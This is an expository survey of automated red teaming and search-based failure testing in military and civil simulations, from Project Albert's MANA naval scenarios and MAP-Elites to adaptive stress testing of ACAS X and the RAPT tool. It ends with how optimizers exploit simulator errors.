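The US Marine Corps began Project Albert in 1998 to study aspects of war that its usual methods left out, such as trust, bravery and the way each side adapts to the other. In *Marine Corps Applications of Data Farming*, Forsyth, Horne and Upton (2005) call the project's models "distillations", which are abstract battles that a modeler and a military expert can build together in hours or days.

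Most of the studies below use MANA (Map Aware Non-uniform Automata), a model from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency that grew out of Project Albert. Canada's defense research agency also uses it, according to Amyot-Bourgeois and Nikolakakos in *Canadian Army Today*. Each MANA agent represents a soldier, vehicle or boat and has a speed, a sensor range, a weapon and a set of weights from −100 to 100. A positive weight pulls the agent toward something, such as an enemy, a friend or the next waypoint, and a negative weight pushes it away. At each time step, the program combines these pulls and pushes to move the agent. Events can switch an agent to different weights, so a patrol boat may follow its route until it detects an intruder and then give chase. The agents don't plan ahead, so flanking and swarming come from the weights and waypoints.

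In an early Project Albert scenario, changing a single weight changed how 25 strong blue agents got past 150 weaker red ones. Blue agents went around and lost fewer of their number when the weight steered them away from red, while they fought their way through and reached the goal sooner when it drew them toward red.

Project Albert ran combat simulations thousands of times with different settings, a practice called data farming. Forsyth and colleagues were especially interested in the outliers. They argue that if red wins 999 battles out of 1,000, planners may learn more from the one blue won than from all the others, because they may be able to recreate the conditions that led to it. But blue may also have won that battle by luck, or because of an error in the model that only unusual battles expose.

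In May 2005, two teams led by Marine planners tried the method in a week-long contest in Stockholm. Each commanded a reinforced infantry battalion trying to secure the same airport. The teams wrote plans by day, and supercomputers in Hawaii ran them against each other in MANA by night. Each team produced 12 plans in the equivalent of two working days, while a Marine headquarters at that level normally develops two or three in two to three days. The teams could also use the results to find out which enemy plan was the most dangerous, which staff normally decide before wargaming. Forsyth and colleagues describe the method as a planning aid for exploring possibilities, not predicting outcomes.

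### Automated red teaming

People wrote every plan in Stockholm. Automated red teaming gives that job to a search algorithm. Upton, Johnson and McDonald, in *Breaking Blue*, described an early test in 2004, in which red attacked a guarded structure. The procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts choose which of red's parameters the search may change, and represent each red plan as a list of those values. Blue's parameters stay fixed.
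2. The program creates a first population of plans at random. Upton and colleagues used 80.
3. It plays each plan in many battles, because luck affects every one, and averages the results into a score. They used 50 battles per plan.
4. It selects high-scoring plans and makes altered copies of them. Some versions also combine parts of two plans.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, in this case for 25 generations, which comes to 100,000 battles.

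Upton and colleagues found that changing parameters alone left little room for new kinds of plans and proposed letting the search change the agents' structure as well. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories and its partners then developed the method further, mostly in naval scenarios.

The parameters chosen in step 1 limit what the search can discover. In *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming*, Zeng, Decraene and colleagues (2011) report that a simple MANA model may have more than 1,000 parameters, of which experts typically select fewer than ten. They warn that searching so few may only confirm what the experts already suspected. They instead let the search change 60 or 80 parameters of an attack on an anchorage. With 60 parameters there are about 10¹³⁴ possible plans, and each search tried at most 10,000 of them. Adding parameters allows the search to find unexpected plans, but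 also makes it more likely to miss the best one.

### Slipping past a coastal patrol

Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, used a DSO scenario in which three armed patrol boats guard a coast and two to five unarmed red boats try to land. The search set red's speed and several weights for approaching or avoiding friends and enemies. Each search ran 20,000 battles, and the researchers repeated it 20 times for each size of red force. With n red boats, the score was

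score = (share of battles in which a boat lands × n²) − average boats lost + n

Two red boats learned to go wide around the patrol. In groups of three, one boat distracted the patrol while the others slipped past. In larger groups, some boats approached the patrol as decoys while the rest avoided contact. In 50 new battles, the two-boat plan succeeded 95% of the time and lost 0.38 boats on average, while the five-boat plan succeeded 98% of the time and lost 1.24.

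Part of this pattern may come from the scoring formula. It makes a successful landing worth four lost boats when red has two boats and 25 when red has five, so it favors sacrificing decoys more in larger groups. The search could also raise red's speed without penalty, and red's speed reached the maximum of 100 every time. Blue's boats patrolled at 60 and chased at 80, so some of red's success may come from faster boats rather than better tactics.

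The researchers then ran the search for blue against the two-boat plan. Red's success rate fell to 32%, and its average losses rose to 1.46 boats. During a chase, the new blue boats moved at 100 and spread out. A commander can order boats to spread out, but a higher top speed may require new engines. Ranjeet and colleagues warn that blue had adapted to only one kind of attack and might still lose to a different red plan.

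### Evolving both sides of a convoy battle

DSO's Automated Co-Evolution (ACE) program repeats this exchange automatically. In *Team 1*, Lauren, Silwood and colleagues (2009) used it to study a frigate that protects a lightly armed troop ship from seven fast boats. Three of the boats carry suicide bombers and four carry rocket-propelled grenades. More than 30 neutral vessels make the attacking boats harder to identify, and the frigate may fire only after a boat comes within 500 meters.

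In each of five rounds, ACE first searched for a better blue plan and then for a red plan to beat it. It varied three weights in the blue plan, such as how closely the frigate stays with the troop ship, and each red boat's starting point and waypoint along one axis of the map. Red's main goal was to damage the troop ship, and its own losses only broke ties. The process took about 28,000 battles and 20 hours on a computer cluster.

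The analysts also ran two variants. In one, four boats attacked from the north and three from the south. In the other, the frigate lost its main gun and close-range defensive gun. The table shows the average damage rate for the troop ship after blue's search and then after red's.

| Round | Original scenario | Attack from two sides | Weakened frigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
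| 2 | 0 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 → 0.35 | 0.10 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 1.00 |

In the original scenario, blue found a defense that held up fairly well even after red adapted to it. By trailing behind the fleeing troop ship, the frigate separated the attackers and could pick them off. Red responded by attacking in a simultaneous swarm or in successive waves. Its last plan had a 40% chance of doing damage and lost an average of 6.25 of its seven boats. Each figure comes from only 20 battles, so a measured rate of 35%, for example, could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

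When red attacked from two directions, whichever force adapted last usually won. The northern boats drew the frigate toward them, which let the southern boats reach the unprotected troop ship. The search found this lure, but the analysts had to supply the two-directional attack because red's adjustable parameters did not include it. The weakened frigate usually failed even when blue adapted last, which suggests that it needed better weapons more than better tactics. Lauren and colleagues caution that the scenario's weapons and rules of engagement may not match real ones. They write that blue might need additional capabilities if sea trials showed that a frigate's weapons work poorly against such boats.

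This kind of alternation can go in circles, as repeated training does in rock-paper-scissors. *Red teaming with coevolution* (Hingston and Preuss) presents an algorithm that evolves strong strategies along with dangerous counter-strategies. A strong plan paired with the attack most likely to defeat it is more useful to planners than whichever strategy won most recently.

### A surprising plan that came from the model

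In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010) simulated an attack by five red boats on ten anchored merchant ships guarded by seven patrol vessels. Their search could change each red boat's route, including the number of waypoints, its aggressiveness, and its tendencies to stay with other boats and follow the route. They ran six searches, each testing 20,000 plans in 30 battles per plan.

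Red's two goals were to destroy merchant ships and to avoid losing its own boats. The program scored the goals separately and kept each plan unless another did at least as well on both and better on one. On average, one of the plans it kept lost one boat and destroyed 4.93 merchant ships, while another lost 3.1 boats and destroyed 7.97 ships.

Of the 139 best plans, 137 used only one waypoint between a boat's starting and final positions. Decraene and colleagues had expected more elaborate routes, in which some boats drew off the patrols. They suspected that the anchorage was too small for longer routes to help red. To check, they enlarged it, doubled the number of merchant ships and left red with a single boat. In this version, 43 of the 46 best plans used two or more waypoints. In one, the boat passed through gaps between the patrol routes, destroyed 9.27 ships on average and survived 80%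 of the time.

The paper also reports that a time limit in the simulator may have affected an earlier study of the same scenario, in which routes with three waypoints seemed best. The simulated battles ended before boats could reach a fourth waypoint. The limit did not give red a false way to win, but it may have kept the earlier study from finding better plans.

The researchers handled the surprising result well: they proposed a cause in the model, changed that part and predicted what would happen. The new plan needs to be tested in the same way. One boat destroying nine ships in a raid is a reason to check the simulated weapons, and the gaps between patrols are a blue weakness only if real patrols keep to predictable routes that an attacker can observe.

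### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

A search guided only by the score can get stuck. Suppose red earns points for getting close to an installation. Boats that head straight for it score well until they meet the patrol, while boats that first sail the other way around an island score badly until the end of the trip. The search may discard the long route before any boat completes it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception and propose a search that ignores the goal and rewards only new behavior.

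Novelty search works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses how to describe behavior in numbers, such as the point where a raid reaches the coast.
2. The program runs a plan and records its behavior.
3. It measures how far that behavior is from the k most similar ones found so far:

   novelty of x = (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors) ÷ k

4. It varies the plans with the highest novelty and adds new behaviors to its archive.

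Suppose earlier raids landed at kilometers 2, 3, 4 and 20, and k is 2. A raid at kilometer 5 is 1 and 2 kilometers from its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty, the average of those distances, is 1.5. A raid at kilometer 12 is 8 kilometers from both of its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 8. The program favors the second raid even if it fails. In Lehman and Stanley's maze and simulated walking tasks, novelty search did significantly better than a search that pursued the goal directly. But a red force also has to win, and pure novelty search may use most of its battles to test harmless variations.

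MAP-Elites combines variety with performance. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer divides possible behaviors into cells, and the program keeps the best plan found in each. In an invented coastal attack, the cells could combine the route with the number of boats, and the score could be the share of battles in which a boat gets through. A few random plans might fill the grid like this:

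| Route | 2 boats | 4 boats | 6 boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.10 | empty | 0.35 |
| Center | empty | 0.20 | empty |
| South | empty | empty | 0.30 |

The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored plan at random, say the one with four boats in the center.
2. It changes the plan at random, and this time the change moves the waypoints south.
3. It runs the new plan, which scores 0.55.
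4. It finds the matching cell, south with four boats. The cell is empty, so the program stores the plan there.

Next, the program might pick this new plan and add two boats. If the result scores 0.50, it replaces the 0.30 plan in the cell for six boats in the south. If a change to the northern six-boat plan then scores 0.25, the program discards it, because that cell already holds a plan that scores 0.35. After thousands of repetitions, the grid might look like this:

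| Route | 2 boats | 4 boats | 6 boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Center | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| South | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

An ordinary search would report only the attack by six boats through the center. Blue's designers might then move a patrol boat to the center from the south, where two attackers already get through 60% of the time. Extra boats barely help red in the south, so blue's weakness there is probably a gap in the patrol rather than a shortage of weapons. If the 0.90 plan turns out to depend on a simulator artifact, the archive still gives the testers eight others to examine. Once they repair blue, they can replay all nine as a quick check before searching again.

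Like other searches for failures, the grid doesn't show how often blue will fail. Testers should check its scores in new battles. A low score shows only that the search found no good attack of that kind.

### MADRID and simulated football

The blue forces in the naval studies were MANA agents, which used weights in place of real decision-making. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead applied MAP-Elites to TiZero, an already trained learning system that plays Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and outperformed earlier programs by a wide margin.

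Their method, MADRID, searches for situations in which TiZero plays badly. Each situation gives the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. The grid divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball. It has a separate layer for each of 51 comparison players, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. MADRID moves the players and the ball slightly at random and measures how much better a comparison player does than TiZero from the same position:

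regret = (comparison player's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. If a comparison player scores from a position, the regret is 1 when no goal is scored with TiZero playing from there, and 2 when TiZero concedes. The program averages the regret over four repetitions.

If red wins a military simulation, blue's software may have made a mistake, or the mission may have been hopeless. Testers can check which by replaying the same attack against a different defender. If even a simple scripted defender does better, a better result was possible, and blue's decisions are probably at fault.

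On random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, as expected for the strongest program. But in around 90% of the situations that MADRID found, the nominally weaker comparison player did better than TiZero. It scored in about 70% of them, within 128 time steps (a full game lasts 3,000). TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle an opponent who walked with the ball. These are real weaknesses in the simulated game that TiZero was built to play. However, MADRID places the players directly, so some of the positions may rarely occur in a match. A military tester would have to check that an enemy could bring about the starting situation before treating such a finding as urgent.

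### Keeping many plans for both sides

Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME) evolves both sides and keeps a varied set of plans for each, whereas MADRID's target never changes. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues wrote it with armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency, and describe it in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025). In their main experiment, GAME starts with 100 random blue plans and collects up to 25 different red plans against each one. It then sorts the red plans into 100 groups by behavior and keeps the best plan from each group. New blue plans evolve against those 100, and the sides alternate for 20 generations of 100,000 battles each.

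GAME uses an image-recognition model to turn video frames of each battle into a long list of numbers, and it compares battles by those numbers instead of sorting them into a fixed grid. It stores a new plan if the plan's battle differs more from every stored battle than the two most similar stored battles differ from each other. It then removes one of those two.

Anne and colleagues tested GAME in Parabellum, a battle game with 160 units a side, including archers, cavalry and healers. All units on a side follow the same decision tree, with rules such as "attack the weakest enemy in reach". In the last generations, about 60% of the full version's strategies were still new, while a version that kept only the best plan against each opponent had almost stopped finding new ones. The full version also produced significantly stronger plans than most of the reduced versions, including one that sorted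 battles by remaining health and duration instead of images. The full version covered a wider range of behavior than that one, but the comparison favors the full version because the researchers measured coverage with the same image model that guided its search.

An arms race developed in one of three runs. The share of red plans that attacked the weakest archers rose from 0% to 40%, and the share of blue plans that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs. A tester who ran the search only once could easily have missed the attack on the archers.

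### Choosing opponents by tournament

GAME picks the opponents for the next generation partly by how different their battles look. But a battle's appearance depends on both sides, and a plan can score well because it faced a weak opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026), again with armasuisse, therefore adds a tournament. Every stored plan plays all 50 of the previous opponents, and the program ranks those opponents by how well the plan does against each. Two plans count as different if they produce different rankings. For example, if one red plan does best against fast defenders and another against slow ones, they count as different challenges even if they look alike on video.

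The paper defines six measures, all based on a final tournament among the plans from every version of the method:

- **Win rate** is the share of opponents that a side's best plan beats.
- **Elo score** also gives credit for beating strong opponents.
- **Robustness** is the worst result of the plan whose worst result is highest.
- **Coverage** is the share of the different kinds of challenge that the set contains.
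- **Expertise** takes the set's best answer to each opponent and reports the score of the weakest of those answers.
- **Adversarial QD score** is the smallest number of opponents needed to beat every plan in the set at least once.

The researchers tested small neural networks in three games. Pong is a simple table tennis game. In cat-and-mouse, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile mouse. In the third game, two pursuers chase two evaders around an obstacle. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 is a win. The table gives the median score of 20 runs for the original method and then for selection by ranking. Both methods used the same total number of games.

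| Side | Win rate | Expertise | Adversarial QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 53.8% → 59.8% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 |
| Pong, right | 57.5% → 64.1% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 |
| Cat | 42.0% → 56.7% | 0.47 → 0.81 | 1 → 2 |
| Mouse | 85.2% → 87.4% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 2 → 3 |
| Pursuers | 37.5% → 48.0% | 0.49 → 0.58 | 1 → 1.5 |
| Evaders | 90.6% → 91.9% | 0.56 → 0.76 | 3 → 3 |

The cat improved the most. The original method typically left at least one mouse that no cat in the set could catch, whereas with ranking, every mouse in the tournament could typically be caught by at least one cat in the set. An expertise of 0.81 means catching even the hardest mouse in about two seconds of the five-second game.

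Robustness was below 0.5 on every side, so no single plan could beat all opponents. Yet in both chase games, every opponent in the tournament lost to at least one plan in the other side's set. Success therefore depended heavily on knowing the other side's plan, as it did for the troop ship attacked from two sides. In a military test, blue's result against a varied set of attacks may likewise depend on whether blue can recognize each attack in time.

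The original method did about as well as picking opponents at random. Plans that look different on video don't necessarily pose different problems for the other side. Ranking produced stronger sets but did not always raise coverage. For the left side in Pong and for the pursuers, coverage was lower than with the original method. Even with ranking, three opponents were enough to beat every plan in a set of 50, so these games contain few distinct strategies. The results support choosing opponents by tournament but do not show how many different attacks the method would find in a realistic battle.

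### What the archives leave out

Someone still has to decide what counts as a different plan. The hypothetical grid of routes and boat numbers has no separate cell for an attack that differs only in its use of radio silence. GAME's image model avoids hand-chosen axes, but it cannot distinguish jamming from no jamming unless the difference is visible in the video. Ranking plans by their results can miss differences that the simulator does not model, as can results-based measures of a league's variety.

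The simplicity of the simulated agents also limits these studies. Decraene and colleagues argue that simple models can reproduce the main interactions of a battle without modeling details such as wind, but they also suggest moving to more detailed simulators. In Parabellum, evolved units came to favor attacking the farthest enemy or a random one, partly because this avoided wasting several attacks on the same target. That tactic would be of little use to real troops if distant targets were much harder to hit. In the naval studies, a red plan that beats the simple MANA defenders may reveal a gap in a patrol route, but it does not show how a particular autonomous system's targeting software would respond.

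Upton and colleagues expected automated search to be only the first step, followed by detailed simulations, wargames and live drills. The coastal, convoy and anchorage studies report no such follow-up. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier Singapore work in which the search found tactics that the researchers had not thought of in their own manual red teaming. This is some evidence that the search is inventive, but its strength depends on how imaginative those few analysts were. A stronger test would have experienced naval officers attack the same blue force with the same boats and rules, then compare the weaknesses they found with those the search found.

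## Automated search for failures of a system under test

The searches in the naval studies scored red's plans by the damage they did, no matter how odd the plans were. Engineers who test civil aircraft, cars and ships need to be more selective, because almost any vehicle will fail if the simulator makes conditions bad enough. A car can't avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment, and finding that out does little to help engineers improve the car. The engineers therefore search for failures that are reasonably likely, or for conditions in which a small change makes the system behave very differently.

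### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a reinforcement learning problem. The search agent controls whatever the tester treats as uncertain, such as gusts of wind or the moves of other vehicles. These choices are the disturbances. The tester supplies a model that gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance x in each situation s. The agent then earns

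- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus, R, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing

The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and very negative for a rare one, so each unlikely disturbance lowers the agent's total reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the one whose whole sequence of disturbances is most likely. The reward for adversarial policies like those that beat KataGo has no such term, so they gain nothing by choosing a likelier route to a win.

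Suppose that a drone has to avoid another aircraft, the agent chooses three moves for that aircraft, and R is 100. Two sequences end in a collision:

| The other aircraft's moves | Probability of each move | Probability of the sequence | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight, violent dive | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.000081 | −9.4 | 90.6 |
| Three gentle turns toward the drone | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 93.1 |

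The agent prefers the gentle turns, which are about 12 times as likely as the dive. Without the logarithms, both sequences would earn 100.

The bonus has to be large. If the aircraft flies straight three times and misses the drone by one meter, the agent receives −0.3 for the moves and −1 for the miss. With a bonus of zero, this near miss would outscore both collisions, and the search would converge on it.

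### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft gets too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

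The agent controlled the simulated pilots' turns and airspeed at all times, and the rest of their flying when they had no instruction to follow. The probabilities came from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar records. The pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so an ordinary tree search could not save the simulation's state and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead had the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Replaying the seeds up to a given point recreates the encounter to that point, and the search can then try a different continuation.

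A search of 100 starting situations with two aircraft found near-collisions in 18, and a search of 100 with three aircraft found them in 25. Random simulation with the same computing time as the two-aircraft search found none.

Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told one pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed toward the other aircraft from below. Other failures involved very fast turns or descents, or pilots who first did the opposite of what ACAS X told them.

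The most useful finding came from encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some cases all three received conflicting messages and then an instruction to fly at the same vertical rate. They closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The search found this weakness independently of the developers, who already knew of it and were working on it.

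Some of the other failures reflect the simulator more than the system under test. In several, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated toward another as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first instruction, which makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator omitted this effect. The probability model therefore overestimated the likelihood of these failures, although the maneuver is physically possible.

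Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for making only one of them fail. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS had one. The 28 came from only ten starting situations, so many were probably variations on the same failure. This comparison is a good way to check whether an update to blue has introduced new flaws, but a poor measure of the two systems' relative safety.

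### When the other vehicle is an enemy

The likelihood term resembles the penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play. It makes sense for pilots who are trying not to collide, but an enemy is trying to make blue fail. A model based on peacetime traffic would rate a coordinated attack as extremely unlikely, so the search would avoid the behavior that a military tester most needs to see.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an agent to steer several ships into the path of a vessel with collision-avoidance software. They used a different way to keep these ships realistic. The agent can choose a ship's next waypoint only when that ship reaches its current one, and each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. The reward also discourages abrupt turns. In earlier work of this kind,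 the agent adjusted the ship's motion at short, fixed intervals and produced jerky, implausible pursuits.

Sitorus and colleagues added more ships because a previous version with one hostile ship had found near-collisions but no collisions. They report that the trained agent worked in different traffic situations and could be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance software. Several merchant ships would hardly ever converge on one vessel like this by accident, but hostile boats might well do it. For a military test, limits on how a boat can move are easier to justify than a guess at how often its crew would attack.

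Other recent searches give the agent control of signals or traffic. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) searches for cases in which false GPS signals make drones hit an obstacle or one another. It covers swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and position errors of 5 and 10 meters. An enemy could cause such errors deliberately, so this kind of search is close to a red force. However, a collision in the simulator is a blue weakness only if real receivers would accept the false signal. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find situations that destabilize a drone traffic management system.

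Military use of these methods is less developed. A *White paper* (2026) on moving civilian research into defense describes OpenSBT, an open-source search tool that engineers have used with the car-parts maker DENSO to test automatic emergency braking. It proposes using the same kind of search for new goals, such as finding the jamming or spoofing that makes a drone lose its way. The search algorithm should transfer easily, but a believable simulation of jamming and the drone's sensors will probably be harder to build, and errors in that simulation would produce simulator artifacts.

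### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Military test ranges can run only a few live trials of an autonomous vehicle, so the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help choose them. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains that RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly might close a channel, so that an underwater vehicle heads home instead of finishing its mission.

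The test engineer first lists what can vary, such as obstacle positions and start times, and defines how to score the vehicle. RAPT runs a batch of scenarios and then chooses more, favoring those that are far from any already tried and whose nearest neighbors had differing results. Finally, it groups the scenarios by result and pairs up close neighbors from different groups. Each pair shows the engineer two nearly identical situations in which the vehicle behaved very differently.

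Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, used an adaptive search to test a simulated underwater vehicle in scenarios with 18 variable settings. The vehicle had to survey three areas, surface to transmit data during a set period, stay out of a forbidden zone and return home. Mullins compared about 883,000 usable runs chosen by the search with 850,000 spread evenly over the possible scenarios, though with 18 settings even a million runs leave large gaps. The search took at least 50% more of its samples from each of the rarer types of boundary, but its samples were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary.

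One pair of scenarios differed mainly in the period for transmitting data. With the longer period, the vehicle spent more fuel looking for a way past a barrier and failed its mission, but got home safely. With the shorter one, it gave up sooner and had enough fuel left to finish the mission, but crossed the forbidden zone on its way home. An engineer who looked only at the barrier would probably have missed the connection between the transmission period and the outcome. Because Mullins deliberately gave the vehicle imperfect decision-making to make its results vary, the study is better evidence about the search than about how often good software has such flaws.

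Random effects can obscure the boundary between success and failure. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) added errors to the simulated vehicle's navigation. As the errors grew, the same scenario could succeed on one run and fail on the next, until almost every scenario seemed to lie on a boundary. Measuring distances to waypoints and to the recovery point, instead of success or failure, solved much of the problem, because a vehicle that clips a forbidden zone through navigation error follows almost the same path as one that just misses it, while a vehicle that decides to return early follows a very different path.

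In November 2017, the team tested the method at the Navy's range at Keyport. They chose five pairs from 120,000 simulated scenarios to run on a real underwater vehicle, and had time for only 24 runs. The tide data they had received had almost no relation to the actual currents, and the vehicle did not travel at the speed assumed in the simulation.

Two pairs matched the simulation closely, though bad weather limited one to a single run of each scenario. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then took a different route. In the remaining two, both scenarios at first fell on the same side of the boundary. The team had expected this might happen because they had simulated many small variations of each chosen scenario. They changed the transmission period in one pair and the starting fuel in the other, and the vehicle then showed both behaviors.

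This is better evidence than the naval red-teaming studies offer, because it shows that behavior found by a search can also occur on real equipment. It also shows that a simulator can correctly predict what a vehicle will do but get the exact timing wrong. However, the vehicle ran APL's own stand-in software and faced obstacles and deadlines instead of an enemy.

RAPT could still be useful with a red force. Suppose that the defense at Palmas's site stops twelve drones when they arrive two seconds apart but lets several through when they arrive 1.8 seconds apart. A search for the most damaging attack might report only that twelve drones arriving at once get through. If RAPT found the boundary between two and 1.8 seconds, a commander would see how little the enemy has to improve.

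### Possibility and frequency

A search can show that a system can fail, but it does not measure how often the system will fail. In the search of two-aircraft encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision in 18% of the starting situations. That is roughly a thousand times the rate of about 0.017% for a later prototype in nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters from the same traffic model.

Random testing can put a limit on the failure rate even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each run. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

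(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

After about 300 runs without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

This works only if the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. An optimizer's runs meet neither requirement, because it chooses each one based on the results of earlier ones. If a search spends 300 runs on variations of an attack from the north and blue never fails, testers learn nothing about an attack from the south. Sitorus and colleagues repeat a definition from the safety literature under which a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure. That standard is too weak unless the testers know how good the search is at finding failures.

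Engineers can measure how well a search finds flaws by planting known ones in copies of blue, such as a blind spot in one radar or a targeting rule that ignores slow drones, and giving each copy to a search team that doesn't know what the flaw is. If a search finds 18 of 20 planted flaws and then finds none in the real system, that is much better evidence that the system lacks such flaws than if the search had found only three of the planted ones. The evidence covers only flaws similar to those planted.

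### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate how often failures occur. They choose runs from a distribution q(x) that favors likely failures, then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in actual use, and f(x) is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × [sum of f(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over the n runs]

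Take again the blue force that loses to three of 1,000 equally likely red plans, a failure rate of 0.3%. Suppose that a search has marked ten plans as suspicious, including those three. The testers draw half of their runs from the ten and half from the other 990. Each suspicious plan then has a 5% chance of selection instead of 0.1%, so each failure counts as only 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02. In 200 runs, blue will lose about 30 times:

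30 × 0.02 ÷ 200 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. Ordinary random sampling would need almost 12,000 runs to be as precise.

The result is less reliable if the search missed a losing plan. Suppose only two of the three losing plans are among the suspicious ten. The testers then have about a 10% chance of drawing the third plan in 200 runs. If they don't draw it, they will report a failure rate of about 0.2%, with a small margin of error that doesn't account for the missing plan. If they never draw from the other 990 plans at all, no number of runs will reveal the mistake. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) likewise warn in a NASA presentation, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, that speeding up the discovery of rare failures can make the estimated probabilities misleading.

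The harder problem in a military test is p(x). Imagine that the enemy learns about the three losing plans and uses them half the time, choosing equally among them. Each now has a probability of about 16.7%, so each failure counts as 16.7 ÷ 5, or 3.33. The same 200 runs with the same 30 losses give

30 × 3.33 ÷ 200 = 0.5, or 50%

With blue unchanged, the estimate has gone from 0.3% to 50% because of a different assumption about the enemy. More simulation would not show which assumption is right.

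Testers can still apply importance sampling to weather, sensor noise and mechanical faults to estimate how often each attack would succeed, and report each estimate separately. If they also report an overall failure rate, they should state the probability they assumed for each attack, so that a commander who expects a different enemy can recalculate the overall rate.

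## Cases of opponents exploiting the simulator

An estimate of how often an attack succeeds has little value if the attack depends on an error in the simulator. Search tends to find such errors because it favors whatever scores highest. The best-documented cases come from evolved creatures, a game of hide-and-seek and a tournament for imaginary space fleets. These cases fall into five groups, according to what the simulator gets wrong: physics, sensing, timing, scoring or costs.

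### Errors in physics

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of connected blocks. Some of the swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. Suppose that a body part swings like a weight on a spring, f times a second, and that each step lasts h seconds. Euler's method then multiplies its energy at every step by

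1 + (2πfh)²

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while one that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 50 times the energy it started with. Sims's jumpers exploited a different error, a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way. After Sims fixed both errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

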